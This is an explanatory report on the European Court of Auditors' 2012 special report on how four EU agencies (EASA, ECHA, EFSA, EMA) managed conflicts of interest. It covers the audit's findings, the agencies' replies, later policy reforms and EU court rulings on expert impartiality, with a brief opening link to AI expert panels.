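# The EU auditors' 2012 report on agency conflicts of interest and what it implies for AI expert panels

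## Why the auditors examined four EU agencies, and how (2010 to 2012)

A conflict of interest arises when a person's private interests or affiliations conflict, or could conflict, with the proper performance of a public duty. Regulators of technical products constantly face this problem, since the people who understand jet engines or pesticides have often worked for the firms that make them. In October 2012 the European Court of Auditors published *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (Special Report 15/2012), which examined how four EU agencies handled the problem and concluded that none did so adequately. The EU and the United Nations have since set up expert panels on artificial intelligence, which also recruit from a small field in which companies employ many of the specialists.

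The European Court of Auditors is the EU's external auditor. Despite its name, it is not a court. It checks accounts and management, and it can recommend changes but not order them. Besides its annual audits, it publishes special reports on single budget areas or management topics, according to its press release for the report on agencies, *Selected EU agencies did not adequately manage conflict of interest situations* (2012).

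The four agencies all work on health and safety:

- The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in Cologne, certifies aircraft as airworthy, writes the specifications they must meet and inspects the national aviation authorities.
- The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), in Helsinki, runs the EU's main chemicals law, known as REACH. It classifies substances and deals with those of high concern.
- The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in Parma, issues scientific opinions on food ingredients, pesticides and genetically modified organisms, on which others then base their decisions.
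- The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in London at the time, evaluates medicines for the EU market together with more than 40 national authorities.

The auditors wrote that they chose these four because the agencies' powers over health and safety exposed them most to the risk of partiality. Igors Ludborzs, the member of the Court responsible for the report, told journalists that repeated media reports and inquiries from the European Parliament were another reason. His remarks appear in AviationPros' *Auditor EU agencies may pose threat to safety*, a reprint of a story by the news site EUobserver. Because the four agencies were not a random sample, the findings give little idea of how the EU's other agencies would have scored.

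### From press reports to an audit

One of the press cases concerned the chair of EFSA's management board, which supervises the agency's administration and strategy. According to the European Parliament's *2010 discharge* file on EFSA, reports in September 2010 linked the chair directly to the food industry. The chair was also a director of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a non-profit funded mostly by food companies.

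Parliament took up such cases through the "discharge", its yearly vote on whether to approve how an EU body spent its budget and to close the accounts. On 10 May 2011 it adopted a resolution on the 2009 accounts of all the agencies, by 548 votes to 17 with 16 abstentions. The resolution covered subjects including unspent money, recruitment, internal controls and possible mergers of agencies, according to the summary in Parltrack's *2009 discharge* (2011), a copy of the parliamentary record. One item called for a comprehensive analysis of how the agencies managed potential conflicts of interest, and the auditors cite it as the origin of their work. On the same day the European Parliament (2011) postponed approval of EMA's 2009 accounts by 626 votes to 23, noting that the Court had qualified its opinion on the legality of the agency's transactions.

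The dispute grew while the auditors were preparing their report. In March 2012 a parliamentary committee voted 15 to 7, with 4 abstentions, to hold back approval of EFSA's 2010 accounts. It also asked EFSA to treat its experts' work on ILSI task forces as a conflict of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory noted in *European Parliament cracks down on EFSA* (2012) that the delay would let Parliament take the coming audit into account. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying and was not neutral in the dispute. On 9 May EFSA's chair, Diana Banati, resigned to return to ILSI Europe, Agence Europe reported in *Conflicts of interest* (2012).

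The next day the full Parliament postponed approval of the 2010 accounts of both EFSA and EMA. Agence Europe's *No 2010 spending discharge for three agencies* (2012) gave shortcomings in the handling of conflicts of interest as the reason. The vote on EFSA was close, 321 to 306 with 14 abstentions, but the resolution setting out the criticisms passed by 481 to 128. Evidently many members agreed with the criticisms but did not want to withhold approval over them. Parliament approved EFSA's accounts on 23 October 2012, twelve days after the audit came out, according to a later entry in the European Parliament's *2010 discharge* file.

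### Actual, apparent and potential conflicts

The auditors took their definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its guidelines on conflicts of interest in the public service (OECD, 2003) distinguish three situations.

A conflict is *actual* when an official has a private interest that could improperly influence how they carry out their current duties. A toxicologist who owns shares in a pesticide maker and is assessing one of its pesticides has an actual conflict, even if the assessment is honest.

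A conflict of interest is *apparent* when a private interest seems able to influence the work but cannot. For example, a committee member's husband might work for an unrelated firm with almost the same name as the applicant. A newspaper reader would not know that the two firms are unrelated.

A conflict of interest is *potential* when the interest would clash with a task that the person does not yet have. For example, a chemist on a food panel may hold a patent on a sweetener that nobody has submitted for review. The conflict becomes actual when the chemist is given the sweetener to review.

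A conflict of interest does not imply misconduct. The OECD prefers to speak of misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption once a private interest has in fact compromised an official's work. The interest can be financial, but family ties, memberships and talks about a future job can also count. For its audit, the Court adopted the widest wording in the guidelines, which covers interests that create a conflict and interests that might. This standard is demanding because an agency can only deal with a potential conflict if it learns of the interest before the relevant file arrives.

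### Why the auditors thought the risk built in

The auditors accepted that some conflicts are inevitable in highly specialised work, where expertise is scarce and industry competes for the same people. About 3,800 outside experts took part in EMA's work and around 1,200 in EFSA's. Many had past or present links to industry through jobs or research funding. At ECHA, EFSA and EMA, such experts sat on the committees and panels that drafted the scientific opinions, so they influenced those opinions directly.

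EASA relied less on outside experts, but its own staff could have similar conflicts of interest. Certifying an aircraft takes technical knowledge that people usually acquire at a manufacturer or a national authority. In May 2012, Parliament had raised the concern that an engineer could join EASA from a manufacturer and then help certify an aircraft he or she had worked on there. It also recognised that EASA made such decisions collectively, which limits one engineer's influence.

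Industry supplied evidence as well as many of the experts. Most of the four agencies' opinions and decisions drew in part on research that industry had carried out or paid for. EMA depended on clinical trials by organisations with a stake in the product. ECHA pointed out in its reply that its procedures require industry research as the starting point, though its assessors also use independent studies and the scientific literature. A regulator could avoid this reliance only by paying for the tests itself, which the auditors did not propose. They concluded that the agencies needed strong systems for managing the resulting conflicts.

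At EASA and EMA, representatives of national authorities or member states held most of the seats on the management boards, and the same authorities did paid work for the agencies. EMA's board decided what the agency paid national authorities for scientific services. The Court had already asked for a payment system based on actual costs, and the board had rejected the latest proposal. EMA replied that it had repeatedly tried to introduce such a system, but its board had not accepted one.

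At EASA, national authorities did certification work under framework contracts awarded without a tender. They were paid flat rates that differed between authorities for the same tasks and did not reflect actual costs. EASA also inspected these authorities. The agency replied that it outsourced only 20% of certification work on average, and that it had completed a tender by the end of May 2012. This kind of conflict involves an organisation more than a person, so a form on which a board member lists shares and consultancies would not reveal it.

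Members of EFSA's board, by contrast, sat in a personal capacity. Four of the 15 had a background in organisations that represented consumers or other interests in the food chain. Three of those organisations also had seats on a platform that EFSA consulted, and the auditors thought this overlap might threaten impartiality. Their case looks weaker here, because the EU law that founded EFSA provides for those four seats, and EFSA replied that neither the board nor the platform takes part in its scientific assessments.

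### The yardstick and the objection to it

The auditors needed a standard to judge whether an agency's arrangements were inadequate, and EU law supplied only part of one. The EU's Staff Regulations require officials to report any personal interest that might impair their independence, ask permission for outside work and declare a spouse's paid employment. Former staff must also report any new job they take within two years of leaving. Even for staff, the regulations had gaps. They did not define a conflict of interest, and they did not require a declaration of interests on appointment or screening of candidates (a check of their interests before appointment).

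For outside experts and management board members the Staff Regulations did not apply at all. What bound these people was the law that had founded each agency, and the four laws differed a good deal. The auditors' comparison gives this picture for outside experts:

| Duty in the founding law | EASA | ECHA | EFSA | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests every year | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
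| Experts declare interests for a specific meeting or task | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agency publishes the yearly declarations | No | No, but the public can ask to see them | Yes | Yes |
| The agency publishes interests declared for meetings | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agency adopts rules on gifts | No | No | No | Yes |

These were legal minimums, and agencies could go further. ECHA published its experts' yearly declarations although no law required it to. But an aviation expert and a medicines expert with identical ties to industry had very different duties.

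The auditors used the OECD guidelines where EU rules were missing or lacked detail, and added the best practices they found at the agencies. The guidelines are a May 2003 recommendation to governments that public bodies describe clearly which circumstances lead to a conflict of interest, have officials disclose their interests on appointment and regularly afterwards, and check that the disclosures are complete enough to act on.

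All four agencies and the European Commission, the EU's executive, objected to this choice. They argued that the OECD had written its guidelines for public officials employed by a public authority, and that anyone extending them to other people by analogy had to allow for those people's different situation. EFSA said that around three quarters of the people subject to the audited procedures were scientific experts and board members, not officials with an employment contract. EMA added that the guidelines did not legally bind its staff, board or experts.

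The agencies were right about the wording of the OECD guidelines. The statement of aims names officials in national administrations and offers general guidance to other branches of government, local authorities and state-owned companies, but it does not mention outside scientists. Still, the Staff Regulations left out EFSA's three quarters, so judging the agencies only by EU staff rules would have missed most of the people who wrote the opinions. EFSA and EMA also described their rules as compatible with the guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the guidelines suit only civil servants.

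In the audit, "not adequate" means that an agency's controls did not match the risk. An agency could fall well short of the auditors' standard without breaking any law, and EASA and ECHA both insisted that they had met their legal obligations.

### What the auditors did, and what they left out

The auditors examined whether the agencies managed conflicts of interest adequately. They checked whether each agency had suitable policies and procedures, and whether it applied them. An agency could therefore fail by having no policy, as EASA did, or by applying a good policy badly.

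The auditors examined management board members, outside experts, staff (especially directors and others with a key role in scientific decisions) and the organisations that represent industry, patients or consumers. At EASA and ECHA they also examined the boards of appeal, which rule on challenges to the agency's decisions. They studied the legal framework, sent the agencies a questionnaire and met managers, staff and boards. They read policies, declarations of interests, minutes of scientific meetings and personnel files. They also checked how the agencies had applied their rules in particular cases, including some that the press, campaign groups or the European Ombudsman had made public. They arranged the results in the order of a person's time with an agency, from selection to departure.

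In describing their method, the auditors do not say how many files they opened or how they picked them. Some cases came from published complaints, so the examples prove that certain failures happened but cannot show how common they were. The audit left out conflicts in procurement and staff recruitment, which the Court covers in its annual audits.

Fieldwork ended in October 2011, a year before publication, and the auditors did not test anything the agencies put into practice after that. ECHA had adopted a new policy on 30 September 2011, so the auditors tested its old one. EMA was rolling out revised rules for experts during the fieldwork, and EFSA adopted its new policy that December. The agencies complained about this in their replies, with some justification, because by October 2012 three of them had already replaced or revised the rules the report described.

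The auditors also declined to rule on individual conflicts because, they wrote, doing so would have required an intensive examination of each situation and led to arbitrary judgements. When they took up a particular case, they checked whether the agency had collected the right information and followed a sensible procedure. They also said they could not assess how the agencies evaluate industry-funded research. The audit therefore made no finding on whether the agencies' scientific opinions were biased or sound.

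The EUobserver story went further than the audit, opening with the claim that the audit had shown conflicts of interest might be putting people's safety at risk. Ludborzs said that unaddressed conflicts may affect health and safety, but the audit measured no such effect. He also told the press conference that the Court must notify OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, when it comes across corruption or fraud, and that it had found neither here.

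## What the auditors found and how the agencies answered (October 2012)

The European Court of Auditors found that all four agencies fell short, to different degrees. EMA and EFSA had the most advanced policies. ECHA's policy had significant shortcomings for its staff and its board of appeal. EASA, the weakest of the four, had no policy of its own outside one department and did not regularly collect declarations of interests, the forms on which people list the jobs, consultancies, shares, grants and family ties that bear on their public task.

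On the day of publication, the European Medicines Agency (2012) issued a press release with a headline about the auditors' recognition of its work. RAPS's trade report, *Auditors Hit EMA for Failing to Meet Conflict of Interest Standards* (2012), made clear that the praise was relative, because the auditors had ranked EMA only against three other agencies that had also failed to meet the standards.

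The auditors listed the policies each agency had for its outside experts. They used the term "breach of trust" for a failure to declare an interest fully and on time.

| Policy for outside experts | EASA | ECHA | EFSA | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of interests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screening before appointment | No | For two committees | Yes | No |
| Breach of trust procedure | No | Yes | Yes | No |
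| Gifts and invitations | No | No | No | Yes |
| Jobs after leaving | No | No | No | No |

On this list alone, ECHA almost matched EFSA, and EMA lacked two safeguards that both had. But ECHA's screening and breach of trust procedure came from its new policy, which the auditors had not tested. EMA had also specified which interests led to which restrictions, while ECHA left this to the judgement of whoever handled the case.

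### Before appointment

The auditors wrote that in most cases the agencies discovered a conflict only after the person had taken up the post. The clearest example comes from EMA, which evaluated the declaration of a scientific committee member only after the Commission had appointed them. EMA found interests that should have ruled the person out, but it could not dismiss them. The member kept attending meetings, and the Commission later granted a new three-year term. By then the member's declaration no longer mentioned those interests, which contradicted both EMA's earlier assessment and the member's published CV. The auditors presented the original appointment and the renewal as separate examples, but EMA confirmed in its reply that they concern the same person.

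EASA and ECHA argued that whoever appoints someone should also screen them. This is reasonable where a government or the Commission chooses the person, but it might not have helped in EMA's case, where the Commission reappointed someone EMA had already judged unsuitable. Screening only works if the appointing body learns the result and acts on it.

EFSA selected its own experts and screened them, but the auditors thought it did so without clear criteria. EFSA disagreed, saying that since 2007 it had screened every candidate twice against clearly specified criteria, which it had tightened in December 2011.

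Work done by national authorities was even harder to control. EASA's contracts obliged these authorities to prevent conflicts of interest, but the auditors found no evidence that EASA ever checked whether they did. EMA's policy did not cover the national experts who worked on tasks EMA had outsourced. EMA replied that it could not intervene in how member states handled their own experts. But by mid-September 2011 it had got every national authority to sign a memorandum making the authority responsible for its experts' independence.

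The auditors also found a gap in EMA's rules for patient and consumer groups. These groups had to disclose their funding every year, but EMA set no limit on it, so a group funded entirely by one drug company could take part in EMA's work.

### During service

New staff at ECHA filled in a declaration of interests, which ECHA kept in a sealed envelope in their personal file. The Court's Igors Ludborzs told journalists that the envelopes had "never been opened", AviationPros reported. The auditors opened some and found that one senior employee had let an apartment to a company with many applications at ECHA. Another had worked for a large company whose applications were now going through his or her unit. A junior employee had worked on projects funded by a company that also employed his or her spouse and had many requests pending.

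ECHA replied that these employees had always said so when a file involved the companies concerned, and that it had never given them such a file. It also stated that no actual conflict of interest had ever occurred at the agency. This may well be true of the three employees, since ECHA examined their cases after the audit, but it could hardly know this about everyone else without reading their declarations.

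ECHA's board of appeal had too little information to recognise a conflict. It knew which company had brought an appeal, but not which other companies had registered the same chemical and so had a stake in the result. Two board members had declared consultancy or similar work on the EU's chemicals law, and no rule kept them off related cases. ECHA pointed out that one appeal can affect hundreds of companies, and that lawyers on the board may not be allowed to name former clients.

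In the hardest case at EFSA, most members of one scientific body had advocated a concept in publications, workshops and expert groups before that body analysed it. Separately, two experts were advising a private organisation while they reviewed the same concept for EFSA. The agency saw no conflict of interest in either situation.

One of the auditors told the press conference that the first case was about toxin thresholds in food, according to AviationPros. That description fits EFSA's working group on the "threshold of toxicological concern", a level of exposure below which a chemical is unlikely to cause harm even if nobody has tested its toxicity. EFSA (2012) had defended this group in a report to Parliament in June. The group's chair had written a 2005 monograph on the method for the industry-funded institute ILSI. EFSA said the monograph summarised existing knowledge for lay readers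 and did not set out an ILSI position.

In its reply to the auditors, EFSA added that such concepts usually come from international standards older than the agency, and that experts must be deeply involved in a subject to contribute to it. This has some merit, since a toxicologist who has published in favour of a method holds a scientific opinion, which is not obviously a private interest. Advising a private organisation on the method at the same time is a much clearer problem, but EFSA gave the same answer to both.

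The auditors also thought EFSA was inconsistent about ILSI. Two members of EFSA's management board gave up their ILSI positions after criticism in the media, yet six scientific experts kept links to the institute, even though the experts, not the board, wrote the opinions. EFSA explained in its report to Parliament that it judged an interest against the panel's remit and the person's role in the panel. By that test, ILSI work on a subject outside the panel's remit did not count.

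Declarations are of little use if nobody checks them against other records. One ECHA employee's declaration left out past jobs that were listed on his or her CV. At EMA and EFSA, some experts' later declarations clearly contradicted their earlier ones, and the agencies did not always ask why.

### How EMA's evaluation matrix worked

EMA had the clearest assessment criteria of the four, meaning written rules that link a declared interest to a restriction. Its staff used a form, dated July 2011 in the version the auditors reproduced, with kinds of interest down the side and roles across the top. Each cell held a code for what the expert could still do. In plain words, part of it looks like this:

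| Interest in a drug company | Committee chair | Committee member | Member of an advisory group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works there now | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Left within the past 2 years | Barred | Sits out discussion and vote | Discusses, does not vote |
| Left 2 to 5 years ago | Barred | Discusses, does not vote | No restriction |
| Owns shares or a patent now | Barred | Barred | Barred |
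| Leads a clinical trial now | Barred | Sits out discussion and vote | Discusses, does not vote |
| Has a grant now | Steps aside for that company's products | No restriction | No restriction |

"Sits out" and "does not vote" apply only to certain products. Suppose a cardiologist left a drug company in January 2011, having worked only on its blood thinner, and joined an EMA committee in July. She could not chair the committee. As a member, she would miss the discussion and the vote on that blood thinner and on rival products for the same condition. She also could not be the rapporteur (the member who leads an assessment and drafts its result) for those products. She could take part as normal when the committee discussed the company's cancer drug.

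If her old job had covered the company's whole range, she would have to stay out of work on all of its products. The form does not mention rivals' products in that case. From January 2013 she could join the discussions but still not vote or act as rapporteur, and from January 2016 her old job would no longer restrict her. This waiting time after an interest ends is called a cooling-off period.

If she had kept her shares in the company, EMA could have used her only as an expert witness, who gives information and answers questions but does not deliberate or vote. Someone still employed by the company could not serve even as an expert witness.

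The rules were much looser for research grants. If the company were funding the cardiologist's research, she could still discuss its drugs, vote on them and even be their rapporteur. The auditors called the restrictions on grant recipients inadequate, and it is hard to see why a few shares should exclude an expert when a large research grant does not. EFSA's rules had a similar gap. The chemical company Dow had funded dioxin research at one panel member's university, which the rules did not count as a conflict because the money did not go to the member personally. EFSA nevertheless asked the member to leave the room in September 2008 while the panel discussed bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics.

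The auditors found other weaknesses in EMA's rules. An expert's spouse could own a large stake in a drug company without any effect on the expert's role. Former industry employees faced looser limits as experts than as EMA staff, although the experts had more influence on the science. EMA also had no procedure for checking committee members' interests when it appointed them as rapporteurs.

EMA made mistakes even with good criteria. It gave two experts its lowest risk level although both had worked for drug companies and should have faced restrictions. It also cleared a third, who had been an industry consultant until August 2007, without asking for details. EMA replied that its evaluation of the third expert was preliminary and made before its new policy formally applied, and that it imposed restrictions once it had more information.

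### When someone hides an interest, and when they leave

EFSA had used its breach of trust procedure against two experts, who both resigned from their panels as soon as it began. EFSA reported that they had failed to declare a financial interest related to the assessment of chemicals. Its internal auditors then checked the scientific work the two had contributed to and found no signs of bias. One of these checks took more than 400 hours of staff time. The European Court of Auditors still objected that EFSA had no clear criteria for when an undeclared interest should lead to dismissal or another sanction.

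Outsiders could not easily follow how the agencies dealt with interests declared at meetings. EFSA and ECHA published the minutes of their scientific committees, but these did not always name the substance concerned. EMA did not publish its own until July 2012.

None of the agencies had rules on what outside experts or board members could do after they left. Staff had to apply for permission to take new jobs, but the agencies had no criteria for deciding which jobs were acceptable. The auditors mentioned a 2008 case in which an EFSA employee moved to a company active in EFSA's field. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, found that EFSA had not assessed the move thoroughly enough. The Ombudsman added that negotiating a new job while still working at the agency can itself be a conflict of interest.

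The agencies replied that they had no legal power over the later careers of people they did not employ. ECHA identified a flaw in the EU rules for staff, which were written for officials with lifelong careers who might take a side job in retirement, and whose pensions an institution could cut if they broke the rules. Agency staff have temporary contracts and need another job afterwards, often in the industry they know. EFSA said that of 160 employees who had left since 2004, only two had gone to industry in areas within its remit. This figure suggests that the revolving door between regulator and industry was a small problem among EFSA's staff, but it excludes outside experts, whose later jobs the agency did not regulate.

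### The 11 recommendations

The auditors' recommendations follow the same path from appointment to departure:

- On policy (recommendation 1), EASA should create one, ECHA should add clear assessment criteria, and all four agencies should keep developing theirs.
- Before appointment (2 and 3), the agencies should screen candidates and take precautions if someone with a conflict gets the post anyway. EASA and EMA should make sure that those doing outsourced work meet a comparable standard.
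- During service (4 to 8), the agencies should apply clear criteria consistently, using information they can easily get. They should also have agency-wide rules on gifts and breaches of trust, disclose interests declared at meetings, and make training compulsory.
- After service (9), the agencies should deal with later employment together with the bodies that appoint their members.
- Beyond the four agencies (10 and 11), the EU legislator may wish to develop common rules, and other EU bodies may wish to check whether the advice applies to them.

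The last two are only invitations. Yet several of the problems above, such as EMA's inability to remove a committee member, came from laws that the agencies could not change. EASA and ECHA called further EU rules crucial, and EFSA said it would welcome them. Ludborzs said the Court would follow up in a few years, according to RAPS.

### The agencies' defence

All four agencies relied on collective decisions. EASA called its version "no single point of decision". An EFSA panel had up to 21 members and published minority views. One of ECHA's committees could decide only unanimously. At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur each evaluated a medicine before the full committee reviewed their work. EMA complained that the auditors had not considered such safeguards.

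Having many members on a panel dilutes the influence of one biased member, but it helps much less when most of them share an interest or have already taken a side, as in EFSA's threshold case. Members also have unequal influence, because a rapporteur writes the draft that the others discuss. EMA's rules were stricter for chairs and rapporteurs than for ordinary members, so the agency evidently did not think collective decisions were enough protection against bias.

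EMA also warned that overly strict rules would deprive it of expertise and lead to worse assessments, which could harm public health. EASA and ECHA made the same point. None of them offered evidence of how many good people such rules would exclude. EFSA's 2012 renewal of its panels, under its new rules, gives a rough indication. EFSA screened the 447 highest-ranked candidates for conflicts and was left with a shortlist of 384, from which it proposed 169 for appointment. Screening removed at most 63 people, or 14%, and left more than two candidates for every place. Exclusions could still be a problem in narrow specialties, where the one excluded candidate may be the only person who knows the subject.

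EMA and the auditors disagreed about when to check a declaration. The auditors wanted agencies to compare it with CVs, earlier declarations and press reports. EMA thought searching the media and websites would not be worth the cost. It preferred to publish declarations, check them later and punish anyone who had left something out. Publication lets journalists and campaigners do some of the checking for free. But later checks must be backed by sanctions, and EMA had no breach of trust procedure for experts until April 2012, so it could do nothing about the problem it had found with the reappointed committee member.

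ECHA and EASA both said they knew of no decision that an undue interest had compromised, and the auditors had not claimed otherwise. But this defence carries little weight, because ECHA left its staff's declarations unread and EASA did not regularly collect any. EFSA had a better basis for saying that it had never found industry bias in its work, because it had reviewed the opinions of the two experts who resigned, though that review was internal and covered only their work.

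### What EFSA's figures show

To support its case, EFSA reported that in 2011 it screened 8,526 declarations, compared interests with 39,500 agenda items and prevented 356 potential conflicts of interest. In its reply to the auditors, it described these as 356 occasions on which it had excluded experts wholly or partly from its activities. FoodNavigator's *Best of a bad bunch* reported them as 356 excluded experts, which is wrong because the same person can be excluded many times.

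By these figures, EFSA ran its system on a large scale, and declared interests had consequences about once a day on average. The work was not especially expensive. EFSA said that screening and related administration required the equivalent of three full-time staff and €180,000 a year, after it had spent more than €600,000 on software.

The figures cannot show how many conflicts EFSA missed. EFSA could act only on interests that people had declared, and it judged them by criteria that the auditors considered unclear. An expert whom EFSA wrongly cleared would be counted among the screened declarations just like one with no conflict. In the first five months of 2012, EFSA recorded 130 prevented conflicts for 18,198 agenda items, a rate about a fifth lower than in 2011. Experts may have had fewer conflicts or declared fewer, or EFSA may have recognised fewer.

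The two breach of trust cases suggest that some incomplete declarations were missed. EFSA listed both cases among its answers to a 2011 report by the campaign group Earth Open Source, so outsiders may have found omissions that thousands of screenings had not. A better test would be to check a random sample of declarations for completeness, which EFSA's new rules provided for.

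## What changed at the agencies after the report (2012 to 2026)

The agencies began making changes before the auditors published their report. By October 2012, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was excluding anyone with a current financial interest in a drug company, whether or not they held shares, according to its response to the audit. It also restricted experts whose household members had declared direct interests, whereas the auditors had found that a spouse's large shareholding previously made no difference. EMA's breach of trust procedure for experts had applied since April.

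EMA also reported that it had checked the experts involved in selected procedures and found no conflicts of interest. But it judged them by the policy in force when they took part, so it would have cleared any interest the old rules did not cover.

ECHA's 2011 breach of trust rules covered its staff, management board, board of appeal and outside experts. The agency's management board published an updated conflict of interest policy in January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Chemicals Agency strengthens its policy to prevent potential conflicts of interest*.

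EASA needed to change the most. In June 2012 it published declarations of interests from its five directors and asked its management board members to complete theirs by September. It told the European Court of Auditors that staff with an important role in technical decisions would declare their interests later. EASA could only propose a policy for the management board and the board of appeal, and could not make them adopt it.

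### The Council, Parliament and the missing common framework

The auditors had suggested that the EU legislator develop common rules for all agencies, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, was in favour. *Special report No 15/2012* (Council of the European Union, 2012) contains the draft conclusions that the Council's Budget Committee agreed in December 2012. The draft noted with concern that the Staff Regulations did not cover board members, committee members or outside experts, and underlined the "necessity" of following the auditors' suggestion. It also invited the auditors to keep the Council updated on the agencies' progress.

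Parliament had asked for the audit but never finished its own procedure on the report. It referred the report to its Budgetary Control Committee in December 2012, and Parltrack's *Special report 15/2012 (2011 discharge)* lists the file as "lapsed or withdrawn". Members kept pressing EFSA over its rules in later years.

The agencies still have separate policies and no common code. The policies have converged somewhat, since EFSA now takes its definition of a conflict of interest from the Commission's 2016 rules for expert groups. But a scientist who leaves industry faces a cooling-off period of two years at EFSA and three at EMA. The auditors complained about this kind of difference in 2012.

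The European Ombudsman returned to one of the auditors' examples, the EFSA employee who joined the pesticide and seed company Syngenta in 2008, less than two months after leaving the agency. EFSA could have imposed a waiting period or other conditions but did not. In 2013 the Ombudsman recommended that EFSA obtain a precise description of any such job, assess it as thoroughly as possible and record the result, according to FoodNavigator's *Significant action already taken to combat conflicts of interest, says EFSA* (2013).

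### EFSA's rules and the dispute over who has a conflict

In June 2017 EFSA's management board approved a policy with a broad set of cooling-off rules. According to Research Professional News' *Food regulator under fire for weak impartiality rules* (2017), people could not join a scientific panel if, in the previous two years, they had worked for, advised or received research funding from an organisation within the panel's remit. EFSA's executives had wanted to leave out research funding. Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017) credited the board with restoring it, but some members of Parliament still found the policy too weak.

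They objected mainly to its scope. EFSA generally compares a person's interests with the mandate of the scientific group they will join. Nearly all the non-industry participants in EFSA's public consultation wanted it to use its entire remit for the comparison instead, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *EU food safety authority execs reject EU Parliament demands* (2017). Greens/EFA's *We want to get rid of conflict of interests* quoted an even broader demand from Parliament, that the cooling-off period cover all material interests related to companies whose products EFSA assesses and to any organisations they fund.

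This difference alone can produce very different counts of conflicted experts from the same declarations. Suppose a toxicologist advised a sweetener manufacturer last year and now joins the pesticides panel. EFSA would not count this as a conflict of interest, because the panel does not assess sweeteners, but a campaigner who judges interests against EFSA's entire remit would. If they otherwise apply the same rules, the campaigner's total can never be lower than EFSA's.

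The narrow test makes sense if the worry is that an expert has a stake in a particular decision. EFSA's work runs from animal diseases to food packaging, so a broad test would exclude people with no plausible stake in their panel's work. But if the worry is that experts are loyal to whoever pays them, the broad test makes more sense, since a company may have products before several panels. EFSA's current policy, which dates from June 2024, keeps the narrow test for most interests, but it also describes money from organisations with an interest in EFSA's work as a main driver of partiality, which is closer to the critics' view.

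The policy applies the broad test to current jobs and investments. Nobody who works for a business affected by EFSA's opinions, or holds shares in one, can join a panel, whatever the panel's subject and however small the shareholding. EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) sets out the details. Advising such a business counts as employment if it provides more than 25% of an expert's annual income. A toxicologist who earns €80,000 a year, including €24,000 (30%) from advising a food company, therefore cannot join any panel. If she earned only €8,000 from the company, EFSA would treat her as an occasional consultant and exclude her only from groups whose mandate covered that work. The exclusion would last until two years after the work ended.

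A separate threshold limits private money to 25% of the research budget of the expert and his or her team in the relevant field. A laboratory with a €1 million budget for pesticide research could therefore take €250,000 from pesticide makers without disqualifying its head from the pesticides panel. Company contributions to publicly funded projects do not count towards the limit, so the actual share of industry money can be higher.

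Reviewing one's own work, including publications, data and studies, now also counts as a conflict of interest, but reviewing opinions adopted by EFSA's own groups does not. This partly deals with the 2012 dispute about panel members who had advocated a concept before assessing it. Experts could no longer assess their own papers on the concept, but the rule does not clearly cover those who had only argued for it at workshops.

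Checking has also become more systematic. An EFSA officer assesses each expert's yearly declaration of interests, and the legal department then validates the assessment. Twice a year, EFSA or a contractor checks a random sample of declarations for accuracy and publishes the outcome. EFSA can also ask for an expert's income tax declaration.

The auditors had also criticised EFSA for having no clear criteria for sanctions. When it sets a penalty, EFSA now considers whether the omission was deliberate, how much money was involved, how influential the interest was, what role the expert had and when the omission occurred. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal with a ban of up to ten years. If EFSA suspends or dismisses an expert, it must review the scientific work that person contributed to.

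EFSA can grant waivers for working groups and for meetings where experts peer-review pesticide assessments. It must first establish that the person's expertise is essential, that nobody else suitable is available and that the role of "hearing expert", EFSA's version of an expert witness, would not be enough. People with current industry jobs or investments cannot get a waiver.

### How the courts came to judge EMA's experts

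Drug companies took the question of impartiality to the EU's courts. The Commission decides whether a medicine can go on sale across the EU, but it relies on the opinion of EMA's committee for human medicines. A company that disagrees with the decision can ask the courts to annul it, arguing that the experts' procedure was unfair. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have EU bodies handle their affairs impartially.

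In March 2019 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled restrictions on Linoladiol N, an oestrogen medicine made by August Wolff. Oppenhoff (2019), the law firm on the winning side, reported that EMA's committee could not guarantee the impartiality of its main rapporteur. The conflict of interest came from overlapping functions, and the rapporteur's personal conduct was irrelevant.

The Court of Justice limited such challenges in June 2023. The Commission had refused to authorise Aplidin, a cancer drug from the company Pharma Mar, and the EU's lower court, the General Court, had annulled the refusal because two of the experts worked at a university hospital. The General Court treated the hospital as a pharmaceutical company because it controlled a cell therapy centre that met EMA's definition of one. The Court of Justice ruled that this was an error (Court of Justice of the European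 Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the assessment*, 2023). It said that excluding everyone at such hospitals could cause a shortage of experts, particularly on rare diseases, and sent the case back to the General Court.

Pharma Mar still got much of what it wanted. European Biotechnology's *EMA-Gate* reported that the Commission had agreed one expert, who had worked on early trials of a competing product, should not have taken part. The Commission revoked the refusal in June 2024, according to PharmTech (2024).

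The most relevant case for expert panels is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024). D & A Pharma applied in 2018 to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. EMA's committee gave a negative opinion in October 2019, and the company asked it to reconsider. The committee consulted a specially assembled group of experts and gave another negative opinion. The Commission refused the application in July 2020.

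The company objected to two members of the group. "Expert A" was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. "Expert B" was leading a late-stage European trial of AD 04, another drug for alcohol dependence. The General Court saw no conflict of interest. It noted that the group had reached its conclusions collectively and that the company had no proof of bias. It also held that the two drugs were not rivals, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop.

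The Court of Justice disagreed on each point. It applied the test of *objective* impartiality, under which an EU body must offer sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about possible bias. The reasoning went as follows:

- **Proof of bias.** The company did not have to show that an expert had said or done anything biased. The group's discussions were confidential, so it could hardly have found out.
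- **Collective decisions.** A joint opinion does not cure a conflict of interest, because any member may have considerable influence on the discussion. This applies to ordinary members as well as to chairs and rapporteurs.
- **Rival products.** The General Court should have asked whether doctors and patients might see one drug as an alternative to the other. Someone who first tries to drink less may later decide to stop, and a doctor might then switch the prescription.
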